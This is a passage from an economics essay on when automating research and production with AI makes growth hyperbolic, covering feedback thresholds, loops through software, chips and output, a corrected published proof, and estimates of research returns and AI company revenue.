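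In the earlier feedback equation, ε is 1 − 1/d. If d is 1, growth is exponential. If d is 2, ε is 0.5, and doubling output raises its growth rate by 41%. The main text of their paper gives the exponent of Y as d, but the derivation in its appendix gives 2 − 1/d. Both exceed 1 under the same condition, so the error doesn't affect the threshold, but only the appendix's exponent gives the right speed of growth.

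This general result doesn't apply directly to knowledge, because the same research spending produces less and less of it when ideas get harder to find. If knowledge and machines must grow in fixed proportion, the slower one limits the other. Erdil and Besiroglu show that, with constant returns to machines, r must then exceed 1/2 for growth to be hyperbolic. That requirement is correct if knowledge and machines are useful only in a fixed ratio, but it is too strict for the standard production function, in which better ideas multiply the output of whatever machines exist. With that function, capital can grow faster than knowledge and still raise output, so the requirement falls to r + α > 1.

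### Paying for research out of current output

In Aghion and colleagues' model, research uses an accumulated stock of capital, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's it depends on current spending, as in the lab equipment model. Both assumptions lead to the same threshold.

To see why, let research receive a fixed share of output, so that its purchased input is proportional to Y. The equation for knowledge growth becomes

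dg_A/dt = g_A · [fλ·g_Y − (1−φ)·g_A]

where the growth rate of output is g_Y = σ·g_A + α·g_K. If knowledge grows steadily, capital again tends toward a growth rate of σ/(1−α) times g_A. Substituting this into the expression for g_Y gives

g_Y = σ·g_A + α·σ·g_A/(1−α) = σ·g_A/(1−α)

Output therefore ends up growing at the same rate as capital, and one pass through the loop again multiplies the growth rate by γ. A separate stock of compute gives the same result if chips cost a constant amount of output, because the stock's growth rate follows the growth rate of spending with the lag described earlier.

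### How quickly the growth rates rise

The threshold shows whether growth accelerates. To find how strongly, we can look for a path on which capital always grows m times as fast as knowledge, so that both rates rise together. Substituting g_K = m·g_A into the two equations from the first subsection gives

dg_A/dt = [fλ·m − (1−φ)] · g_A²

dg_K/dt = [σ − (1−α)·m] · g_K · g_A

For the ratio to stay constant, the two brackets must be equal. This requires

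m = (σ + 1 − φ) / (fλ + 1 − α)

Putting this value into either bracket gives the strength of the feedback:

dg_A/dt = ε · g_A², with ε = [σfλ − (1−α)(1−φ)] / (fλ + 1 − α)

The numerator is positive exactly when γ exceeds 1. With no purchased research, ε reduces to −(1−φ), the feedback found earlier for a fixed number of researchers. The growth rate of knowledge on this path is proportional to A^ε, so ε is the same as in dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε), where x is knowledge.

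The feedback is weaker for output than for knowledge. Output grows σ + α·m times as fast as knowledge, so it rises by a larger percentage while the growth rate doubles. Its ε is therefore the value above divided by σ + α·m. With α = 0.6 and the other values as before, m is 2.17, and ε is 0.13 for knowledge and 0.057 for output. Growth is hyperbolic, but each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 4%.

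Trammell and Korinek derive the threshold in fewer steps by assuming that capital is always proportional to output. Capital is then proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to A raised to the power σfλ/(1−α) − (1−φ). This exponent is positive under the same condition. The assumption works for explaining the threshold, which is all they use it for, but it would overstate the speed. When growth accelerates, much of the output is too recent for capital to have caught up with it. The table compares the approaches for the economy with α = 0.6.

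| Assumption | ε for output | Rise in growth rate when output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Capital is always proportional to output | 0.150 | 11% |
| Capital takes time to build; current output pays for research | 0.079 | 5.6% |
| Capital takes time to build; research uses the stock of capital | 0.057 | 4.0% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also gives the middle figure. They derive it only as a lower limit on the acceleration, but it is exact once both growth rates rise together. All three values reach zero at the same threshold, so how an economy pays for research affects the pace of hyperbolic growth but not whether growth is hyperbolic.

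### Automating production, research, or half of each

If output buys no research, f is zero and the sum in the combined-returns inequality is just α. Growth then cannot be hyperbolic, however productive the scientists are, as long as production needs some input that output can't buy.

Aghion and colleagues' first example automates all production but leaves the growth of knowledge at a constant rate g, set outside the model. Output is A·K, and the 2017 working paper version by Aghion and colleagues gives its growth rate as

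g_Y = g + s·A − δ

Suppose s is 20%, δ is 5%, g is 1%, and a machine at first produces half its cost in output each year, so A starts at 0.5. Output initially grows by 6% a year. Knowledge doubles every 70 years, so growth rises to 16% after 70 years and 36% after 140. This is the Type I explosion described earlier.

Once output can also buy some research, this becomes a Type II explosion. With α = 1, the sum is 1 + σ·f·r, which exceeds 1 for any positive f. Even a small contribution from machines to research is enough, because capital can grow without human labor and its growth eventually makes up for the small exponent. The feedback may be weak, though. With f = 0.1, λ = 0.75, φ = −0.5 and σ = 1, doubling output raises its growth rate by only 2%, apart from any change in the effect of depreciation.

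In the second example, AI does all research while production still depends on people. Output is A·L, so α is 0, and σ and λ are both 1. The inequality becomes 1/(1−φ) > 1, which holds only if φ is positive, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier overall. The condition is stricter if AI researchers duplicate one another's work. Trammell and Korinek's version requires λ > 1−φ, so if λ is 0.75, φ must exceed 0.25.

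Aghion and colleagues take seriously the objection that φ may be zero or negative. They compare research to fishing and point out that AI may solve problems with the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". They also see a reason φ might rise when AI takes over research. Human research is hard partly because each generation has to learn so much before it can add something new, and an AI system might take in far more of the existing knowledge than a person can.

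A negative φ rules out hyperbolic growth in their second example, but not in the general model. In the economy with α = 0.6, growth accelerates even though φ is −0.5. Ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, but each new idea also increases the capital available for finding the next. Estimates of φ alone therefore cannot show whether growth becomes hyperbolic, because that also depends on what share of the inputs to production can be bought with output.

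The third example, the full model, shows that growth can be hyperbolic before machines can do everything. Aghion and colleagues set α, φ and the exponent on capital in research to one half. Then γ is 2σ, and growth is hyperbolic if σ is above one half. When A is total factor productivity, σ is 1 and γ is 2, so growth is hyperbolic even though people still do half of the tasks in production, and half of those in research if λ is 1. Like the earlier formula for research effort, this result assumes that enough machines can always make up for a shortage of people.

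### Why saving and depreciation drop out

The combined-returns inequality contains neither the saving rate s nor the depreciation rate δ. An economy that invests 40% of its output instead of 20% accumulates capital faster and will accelerate sooner. But s multiplies investment by the same factor at every level of output, so it does not change the percentage by which investment rises when knowledge or capital rises by 1%, and the inequality depends on those percentages.

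The effect of depreciation is less obvious, because it could make the capital stock shrink at first. But with α below 1, capital cannot shrink to nothing, because having fewer machines means more workers per machine, and each machine then produces more. Capital stops falling when investment can replace the machines that wear out. Research continues with the remaining capital, so knowledge keeps rising and capital begins to grow again.

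Depreciation also cannot hold growth down forever when γ exceeds 1. If it did, capital would stay roughly proportional to output, as in Trammell and Korinek's simplified derivation. But that derivation implies that the growth rate of knowledge then rises without limit, and the growth rate of capital rises with it. Investment would eventually add 50% to the capital stock each year, then 100%, so a constant depreciation rate of 10% a year would matter less and less.

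This protection disappears when α is exactly 1. Output per machine is then A^σ regardless of the number of machines, so capital grows at the rate s·A^σ − δ. If s·A^σ is below δ, machines wear out faster than the economy replaces them, however few remain.

Suppose that a machine produces 40% of its own cost each year, the economy invests 20% of output, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then shrinks by 2% a year, and A^σ would have to rise by a quarter before investment could replace the machines that wear out. With σ = 1, φ = 0 and fλ = 0.5, solving the equations shows that knowledge must initially grow by more than 0.125% a year for this to happen. If it grows more slowly, the stock shrinks too fast for research to raise A^σ by that much. Capital and output then shrink toward zero, even though the combined-returns inequality holds.

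A real economy would probably avoid this outcome because people could still work. In Trammell and Korinek's model of perfect substitution, output is the sum of what machines produce and what people produce. Some of the output from human work goes into machines every year, which keeps their number above a minimum greater than zero. Research can then continue until machines are productive enough for their own output to increase their number. Low saving and high depreciation would then delay the explosion rather than prevent it.

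The saving rate could change as growth accelerates. People who expect to be much richer next year have a reason to spend more today, but machines that produce more each year make saving more rewarding. For an economy with fully automated production and steadily improving machines, Trammell and Korinek find that the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless people become ever more reluctant to give up consumption now for consumption later as they get richer. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more generally that it is enough for some investment plan to produce hyperbolic growth, provided that markets do not fail badly. That argument alone shows only that an economy could grow this way. Whether people would choose such a plan depends on the kind of preferences Trammell and Korinek consider.

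### The error in the published proof

The threshold in Aghion and colleagues' third example is correct, but the proof they published in 2019 does not establish it. The proof assumes that knowledge grows faster than capital and multiplies the two growth rates together. With the constants set to 1 and no depreciation, this gives

g_A² > K^(fλ) · A^σ / (A^(1−φ) · K^(1−α))

Since A is eventually larger than K, the proof then replaces K with A in ways that can only make the right side smaller, to get a power of A alone. The last line gives the sum of the exponents as γ − 1, so that g_A must grow at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2). This would prove that growth is hyperbolic whenever γ exceeds 1.

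But the exponents add up to σ + α + fλ + φ − 3. Take σ = 1, α = 0.1, fλ = 0.9 and φ = 0.5, for which γ is 2 and knowledge outgrows capital. According to the published proof, g_A rises at least as fast as A^0.5. Adding the exponents correctly gives a lower bound of only A^(−0.25), which is compatible with slowing growth. By the formula for ε, the growth rate rises as A^0.25. The proof's conclusion that growth is hyperbolic is therefore correct for this economy, but growth accelerates less than the proof implies.

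The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote the review with Korinek, noticed the mistake and gave a correct proof in a note called "Growth given Cobb-Douglas Automation". Jones added the comment "This last step is wrong" to the copy of the chapter on his website. He was happy that the correct proof was not trivial, but he suspected that a simpler one existed. He began testing AI models on the problem, and in December 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave an answer that he found elegant. The note he posted in January 2026 consists mainly of that answer.

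The proof in Jones's note starts by measuring capital and knowledge on different scales, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). On these scales, existing capital no longer slows its own growth, and the same goes for knowledge. Without depreciation, the model becomes

dk/dt = c₁ · a^u, with u = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c₂ · k^v, with v = fλ/(1−α)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The product u·v is γ.

The note goes on to differentiate the second equation and eliminate k. Dividing the first equation by the second leads to the same relation in fewer steps:

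k^v dk = (c₁/c₂) · a^u da

Integrating both sides shows that k^(v+1) equals a constant multiple of a^(u+1) plus another constant. As a becomes large, the added constant stops mattering, and k is proportional to a^((u+1)/(v+1)). Putting this into the equation for a leaves an equation with one variable:

da/dt ∝ a^η, with η = v(u+1)/(v+1)

This is hyperbolic if η > 1, which means v·u + v > v + 1. The v cancels, leaving the condition u·v > 1, or γ > 1. Converting a back into A gives the formula for ε again. The proof also shows that, without depreciation, the economy approaches the path with a constant ratio from any positive starting values of capital and knowledge, which the search for that path had left open. The note treats depreciation only in a short remark, on the grounds that a loss proportional to the capital stock cannot stop feedback that is more than proportional.

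### How much depends on the form of the equations

The last step of the proof uses a test that also works for other equations. If dA/dt = F(A), then growing by a small amount dA takes time dA/F(A). A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if these times, added up from the present level to infinity, have a finite total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the test to models of AI systems that improve AI.

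When F is a power of A, any growth that remains faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. With other functions, growth can remain faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If dA/dt = A·log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which doubles each time A is squared. The growth rate rises without limit, but the successive doubling times of A add up to infinity, so A is finite at every date. The essay suggests that this could happen if A counted AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Only a narrow range of functions behaves this way, and duplicated work or increasingly difficult research could easily slow growth to exponential or slower.

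Delays matter more, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the equations above, capital and knowledge respond to each other continuously, with no minimum time for each cycle of feedback. The essay shows that output can become infinite at a finite date only if the length of successive cycles shrinks rapidly toward zero. If designing, building and installing better machines always took at least six months, growth could still be faster than any exponential, but output would never become infinite at a finite date, even with γ well above 1.

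## Loops through software, computer chips and output

The one-sector model puts all technology into one stock of knowledge and all machines into one stock of capital. It therefore merges three ways AI research can lead to more AI research. AI systems can write better software, so that the same chips do more research. They can design better chips, so that the same budget buys more compute. They can also raise economic output, which pays for more chips of the existing design.

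The loops differ greatly in their delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new AI model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The loops' returns differ too, so growth may accelerate through a combination of loops even if none is strong enough alone.

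### More research from the same chips

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of compute, C, and AI systems do all of its research on software. Let S now stand for the efficiency of the software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort is then C·S, and the idea production function for software becomes

dS/dt = b · (C·S)^λ · S^φ = b · C^λ · S^(λ+φ)

This is the feedback equation again, with ε = λ + φ − 1. Growth is hyperbolic if

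λ + φ > 1

which is the same as λ/(1−φ) > 1, or r > 1. People usually have this loop in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the condition in terms of doublings. If r is above 1, doubling the total research ever done more than doubles software quality. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but more than twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so that doubling takes less time.

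With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.5 and ε is 0.25. If software efficiency first doubles in 12 months, the next doubling takes 10 months and the one after that 8.5 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into a little over six years. With φ = −0.5, r is 0.5. If the first doubling also takes 12 months, the second takes 20 months and the third 34 months.

Aghion and colleagues' second example, in which AI does all research but people still do all production, led to the same inequality. In that economy, however, new knowledge had to raise output before there was more money to pay for research. Better software increases research directly, without the company having to sell anything or buy any chips.

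Better software can make each AI researcher more capable, as well as letting more of them run at once. If doubling S multiplies useful research by 2^m, the condition becomes m·r > 1. With r = 0.75, an m of 1.4 is enough. Forethought considers this a significant upward adjustment, because most data on software progress measure only how much less compute a given task needs.

A fixed stock of chips could also limit which algorithms are useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and co-workers that algorithmic progress in AI has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme case, algorithms above a certain quality would bring no benefit at a given level of training compute. Research might double capability by bringing the algorithms up to that quality, but the software loop would then stop until the company bought more chips.

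Another possible explanation for the evidence is that developers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they already had.

### More compute from the same budget

Chip designers can keep AI research growing without a larger budget. Let H be the compute that one unit of investment buys. With constant yearly investment, the stock of compute settles at a level proportional to H, so doubling H eventually doubles the number of AI researchers.

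The condition for the chip loop has the same form as the one for software. If AI systems do all research on chips and software stays the same, growth is hyperbolic when the returns to chip research, r_H, exceed 1. The chip loop is slower than the software loop because a new design doesn't improve chips already installed.

If AI systems do research on both software and chips, the improvements multiply. Twice as much compute running software that is twice as efficient does four times as much research. For small changes, the percentages add up. Suppose 1% more AI labour eventually leads to 0.7% better software and 0.5% better chips. AI labour then rises by a further 1.2%, more than the original 1%, so growth accelerates even though neither field could sustain it alone.

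Forethought applies this rule to all three loops by adding up their returns and checking whether the sum exceeds 1. But the returns are correlated. If research mostly has to wait for experiments, for instance, greater intelligence will help little in any field, and all the returns will be lower than expected. Likewise, a high return in one field makes high returns in the others more likely. This makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than if the returns were independent.

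### More compute from higher output

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the economy to these two research loops. Their model has three research fields: software S, chip technology H, and general technology A, which raises the productivity of everything else. AI labour N is compute times software:

N = C · S

AI systems do shares f_S, f_H and f_A of the tasks in the three research fields, and a share f_Y of the production tasks that would otherwise need people. The returns to research in the three fields are r_S, r_H and r_A. To find the threshold, we can suppose that AI labour rises by 1% and calculate how much additional AI labour this eventually produces.

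Research effort in software rises by f_S%, so software eventually improves by f_S·r_S%. In the same way, chips improve by f_H·r_H% and general technology by f_A·r_A%.

For output, we need a production function. Let K be conventional capital, such as buildings and lathes, and let α be its share of production alone. Combining people L with AI labour gives

Y = A · K^α · (N^(f_Y) · L^(1−f_Y))^(1−α)

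One per cent more AI labour raises output by (1−α)·f_Y% directly and by a further f_A·r_A% through better technology. Conventional capital then grows in proportion to output, which multiplies both effects by 1/(1−α). The total rise in output is therefore

f_Y + f_A·r_A/(1−α)

per cent. If the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on chips, the stock of compute rises by this percentage plus the improvement in chips. Adding the improvement in software gives the total rise in AI labour, so growth is hyperbolic if

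f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Only the returns to general technology are divided by 1−α. Better general technology raises output, which pays for more buildings and lathes as well as chips, and these raise output again. Software and chips add to AI labour without first raising output.

The condition simplifies to the combined-returns inequality if software and chip technology stay constant. Only the terms for production and general technology remain. Multiplying them by 1−α and moving α to the left gives

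α + (1−α)·f_Y + f_A·r_A > 1

Conventional capital has a share α of production, and AI labour has a share (1−α)·f_Y. Their sum is the accumulable share, the share of production that comes from inputs output can buy, which is what α meant in the one-sector model. With σ = 1, the two inequalities are identical. For example, if conventional capital's share is one third and AI does 40% of the remaining work, the accumulable share is 0.6, the same as in the earlier example of an economy just past the threshold.

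Higher output can push growth past the threshold even when software research alone cannot. Suppose r_S is 0.75, which is too low for the software loop to do so on its own. For illustration, let α be 1/3, r_A 0.5 and r_H 3. Suppose also that AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector it only partly automates. The table shows how large f must be for growth to pass the threshold.

| What AI does | Sum in the condition | Share f needed |
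|---|---|---|
| Part of production and general research | 1.75·f | 57% |
| The same, plus all software research | 0.75 + 1.75·f | 14% |
| The same, plus part of chip research | 0.75 + 4.75·f | 5% |

Software research makes the output loop much easier to complete. Any increase in compute leads to better software, which increases AI labour by a further 0.75 times as much, then 0.75 times that, and so on. AI labour therefore ends up growing four times as fast as compute, and output only has to supply the remaining 0.25 for growth to accelerate.

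Even a little automation of chip research has a large effect here because its assumed returns are so high. Davidson and colleagues also simulate complete automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, and find that growth becomes hyperbolic. Like the one-sector model, the condition above assumes that enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. Davidson and colleagues relax this assumption in a version with bottlenecks.

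The output loop can begin before robots can make chips. Forethought describes a loop in which robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, but in Davidson and colleagues' model, output can pay people to do these jobs. The model assumes that spending twice as much on chips buys twice as many. If skilled workers or factory sites become scarce, that assumption fails and f_Y overstates how much additional compute the economy gets.

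### Spillovers between fields

The terms can be added up because every field in this model affects the others through AI labour. Davidson and colleagues also derive a condition for networks where fields help one another in any pattern. It uses a matrix of spillovers, in which each entry is the percentage rise in one field's yearly flow of discoveries when that field or another improves by 1%.

As an example, take software and chip technology, with all research in both fields automated and a constant budget for chips. Suppose that chips wear out quickly enough for compute to stay proportional to H. Let λ and φ both be 0.4 for software, and let λ be 0.6 and φ be 0 for chips. The matrix is then

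| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly software progress | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rise in yearly chip progress | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Better software raises software progress by 0.4% through more AI labour, and by another 0.4% because earlier discoveries help with later ones. Better chips raise software progress only through AI labour. In chip research, earlier discoveries neither help nor hinder later ones, so the entries for software and chips are both 0.6%.

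Neither software nor chip technology can accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement in either raises its own yearly progress by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, yearly software progress rises by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2%, and so does yearly chip progress. In each field, yearly progress has then risen by more than the technology has improved, so both growth rates are about 0.2% higher.

The number 1.2 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix can scale a set of improvements without changing the proportions between them. Here the proportion is one to one. With other numbers in the matrix, software might have to improve twice as fast as chips for both flows to rise by the same percentage. The theorem is that growth is hyperbolic if the largest eigenvalue is greater than 1.

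A spillover can contribute to acceleration only if its effects eventually return to the field they came from. If people did all the chip research in this example, both entries in the bottom row would be zero. Better chips would still speed up software research, but software would have no effect on chips. The largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.8, and without more people in chip research, growth would slow.

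The sum of returns is above 1 exactly when the eigenvalue is, but the two usually differ in size. In the example, r_S is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and r_H is 0.6, so the sum is 1.27, while the eigenvalue is 1.2. The sum measures the long-run effect of one trip round the loops, whereas the eigenvalue measures how much the yearly flows rise.

The one-sector model can be written the same way, with knowledge and capital in place of the two research fields. The knowledge row of its matrix contains φ and fλ, and the capital row contains σ and α. With f = σ = 1, λ = 0.75 and φ = −0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.88 when α is 1/3 and 1.08 when α is 0.6. As shown earlier, growth dies away in the first of these economies and accelerates in the second.

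### Training, experiments and data

Cunningham and colleagues apply the theorem to a more detailed model of an AI laboratory. They distinguish three uses of compute: training AI systems, running them as researchers, and running experiments. Algorithms, training compute and training data determine how capable an AI system is, and its capability affects both research and economic output.

Their condition depends on five elasticities besides φ, which here measures how existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. Each gives the effect of a 1% increase:

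- a is the percentage rise in capability from better algorithms.
- h is the percentage rise in the yearly flow of new algorithms from greater capability.
- e is the rise in that flow from more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.
- t is the percentage rise in capability from more training compute and data.
- y is the percentage rise in output from greater capability.

AI progress accelerates without any help from outside if

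a·h/(1−φ) + y·t + a·y·e/(1−φ) > 1

The table gives an example with a = t = 1, h = e = 0.5, y = 0.4 and φ = 0.

| Part of the condition | How greater capability leads to more capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a·h/(1−φ) | AI systems find better algorithms | 0.5 |
| y·t | Higher output pays for larger training runs and more data | 0.4 |
| a·y·e/(1−φ) | Higher output pays for more experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms | 0.2 |

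The sum is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If capability had no effect on output, y would be zero and only the 0.5 from better algorithms would remain. In this example, the loops together pass the threshold when y exceeds one third.

The y·t loop needs no new algorithms. An economy could use the same training method forever and spend its additional output on running it at a larger scale. This alone would accelerate progress only if y·t exceeded 1. The condition above assumes that y·t does not exceed 1 and that φ is below 1, because if either assumption failed, progress would accelerate without the other loops.

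Cunningham and colleagues also assume that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. Their condition therefore has no equivalent of f_H·r_H, the term for better chip designs. Including such a term would make acceleration easier. But their condition does include the need for data, which Davidson and colleagues' sum does not represent separately.

Both output terms depend on AI systems being useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy can use. An AI system might become extremely good at making training code run faster but remain little better at running a factory. Algorithms could then improve rapidly while y stayed close to zero, and progress could accelerate only if the algorithm loop was strong enough on its own. Cunningham and colleagues leave the output loops out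 of their rough calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

### When output is one company's revenue

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. A better model attracts more customers, and the company spends the added revenue on compute and data for the next model. One company can often expand without changing chip prices much, so this loop can operate long before AI noticeably affects national output.

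The loop through AI companies' revenue already appears much stronger than the loop through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. But AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and it has grown even faster at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

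Investors can also pay for research before customers do, so Cunningham and colleagues give Y another meaning, the total budget a company can raise from sales and investors. They observe that laboratories have paid for most of their spending with outside investment. Under this meaning, the elasticity y is the percentage by which the budget grows when the company's models become 1% more capable.

Anthropic's revenue did not cover its costs in 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), based on a Reuters report about the company's IPO prospectus, gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion, and total operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Revenue was equal to 63% of compute and infrastructure costs and 36% of total operating expenses. Most of the remaining $8 billion had to come from outside money.

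Revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 while compute spending tripled, so revenue in 2024 covered only about 16% of compute spending. While investors pay for most of its compute, a company can buy compute before it has the revenue to cover it. Compute therefore need not grow in proportion to sales, although the three-part condition assumes that it does.

Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, an issue of a technology industry newsletter, that quarterly revenue now exceeds the cost of compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the public filing, gives a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year and revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

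The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, a figure included in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of this loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued debt that investors could exchange for shares, and the value of that debt rose along with the company's. The charge did not reduce the money available for research.

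Customers' payments have therefore largely replaced investors' money in funding Anthropic's day-to-day spending. These totals combine compute for serving customers with compute for research, so they do not show how much of its research Anthropic funds from sales. A company could also cover its costs this year and still need investors to pay for a much larger stock of compute next year.

Anthropic's plans would require such an expansion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the company raised $65 billion in one funding round in 2026, four times its revenue for the first half of the year. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion. Its compute commitments total about $800 billion, or roughly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless revenue continues to grow rapidly, investors and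 lenders must pay for much of this compute.

An earlier Reuters report put these commitments at $518 billion. Business Standard's version says Anthropic will spend this sum over the coming years, whereas The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) says it will spend it all in the coming year. The longer period is far more plausible, because $518 billion is about 70 times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

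Anthropic also intends to use the software loop. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan, and in his view Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic succeeds, sales would pay for compute and AI systems would improve the software that runs on it, so revenue and automated research would reinforce each other within the same company.

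One company's revenue growth, however, can be a misleading measure of how strong the loop is for AI companies as a group. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to competition from better models. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contracts. A better model can win such customers from a competitor, but that doesn't increase the total money available for AI research.

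AI companies together can grow faster than the economy for a time by taking a larger share of total spending. Like the share of workers in research, that share cannot exceed 100%. As it approaches this limit, AI companies' revenue can keep accelerating only if AI also accelerates the growth of total output.

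## Whether measured returns satisfy the inequality

Whether AI accelerates total output depends on how large r, α and f are. Economists can estimate α from national accounts and r from the history of human research. They have only scattered figures for f, mostly from AI companies.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

On a balanced growth path, knowledge grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as research effort. Dividing the growth rate of knowledge by that of research effort therefore gives r without requiring separate estimates of λ and φ. If research effort grows by 4% a year and knowledge by 2%, r is 0.5.

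This shortcut fails if the economy is still moving toward its balanced path. With g_R for the growth rate of research effort, the growth rate of knowledge changes according to

dg_A/dt = g_A · [λ·g_R − (1−φ)·g_A]

The ratio of knowledge growth to growth in research effort overstates r when knowledge growth is slowing and understates it when knowledge growth is speeding up. For example, if λ is 0.75 and φ is −0.5, r is 0.5. If research effort grows by 4% a year and knowledge is currently growing by 3%, the ratio is 0.75, which is 50% above the true value. Knowledge growth is slowing toward 2%, but after ten years it is still about 2.7%. If λ is 0.1 and φ is 0.8, r is also 0.5, but growth falls only to 2.9% over the same ten years. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide either decline.

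Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review better ways to estimate r. They find that the ratio works well if research effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead if λ is small. With enough data, a statistician can instead fit the whole idea production function. That takes at least four measurements of the stock of knowledge, and more if the equation includes random fluctuations. The estimate of r also changes substantially depending on how those fluctuations enter the equation.

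Better statistics cannot help if the data measure the wrong thing. For progress in chess programs, research effort could mean the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow group started small and so grew faster, which gives a lower r. A measure of effort should at least help to explain progress, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

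### The US economy and computer chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most widely used estimates. It divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, then divides the growth rate of knowledge by that number to get research productivity.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity to measure knowledge in the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity fell about 3.1% for every 1% of growth in knowledge. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is 3.1 and r is 1/3.1, or 0.32.

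The growth rate of knowledge fell by almost half over the period, so the economy was not on a balanced path. Dividing the two growth rates would have given an r of about 0.38. The value of λ matters little unless λ is small. On the same figures, r is 0.31 with λ = 0.75 but 0.22 with λ = 0.25.

Computer chips have much higher returns. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort grew by nearly 7% a year over four decades. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5. This means each doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of the transistor count, even though ideas for better chips have become harder to find.

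Bloom and colleagues could study only cases where they could match a measure of progress with the research behind it. They gave up on the price of light, for example, because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had lowered it, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research. The same problem could affect the estimate for chips, which depend on advances in optics, chemistry and software.

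For the whole economy, the measure of knowledge is total factor productivity, which is uncertain. Its growth is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, so any error in estimating those contributions changes it. For China between 1978 and 2004, one method gives productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another gives roughly zero. US data are better, but Jones has argued that some US productivity growth came from better allocation of resources, not from new ideas. If better allocation accounted for a third of that growth, r would be about 0.21 instead of 0.32.

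Other errors would mean that the true value of r is higher than the estimate. As research expands, it may draw in people less productive than existing researchers, so effort would grow more slowly than the number of researchers. If effort grew a quarter more slowly than Bloom and colleagues assumed, r would be 0.43.

### Automating research alone

In the one-sector model, these numbers are too low for automated research to make growth hyperbolic by itself. The usual estimate of α is capital's share of income. Labour receives about 60% of US income, so α is about 0.4. With fully automated research (f = 1) and σ = 1, the combined-returns inequality becomes

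0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 < 1

An economy with 1% more machines, including the ones that do its research, would end up with only 0.72% more output. Going from f = 0 to f = 1 would still multiply the long-run growth rate of knowledge by 2.1, according to the formula for balanced growth with purchased research, but that rate would remain a fixed multiple of population growth.

To reach the threshold, α has to rise above 0.68, which requires machines to do production work that people do now. Automating a share f_Y of labour's tasks raises α from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6·f_Y, which equals 0.68 when f_Y is 47%. So AI would have to do all research and nearly half of the other work in the economy. If it automated research and production at the same pace, growth would become hyperbolic when it did about 65% of each.

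Erdil and Besiroglu also compare Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 with the threshold but are more optimistic, because they consider AI that can replace workers throughout the economy. Such AI would make α close to 1, well above the 0.68 needed when returns are 0.32. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of AI.

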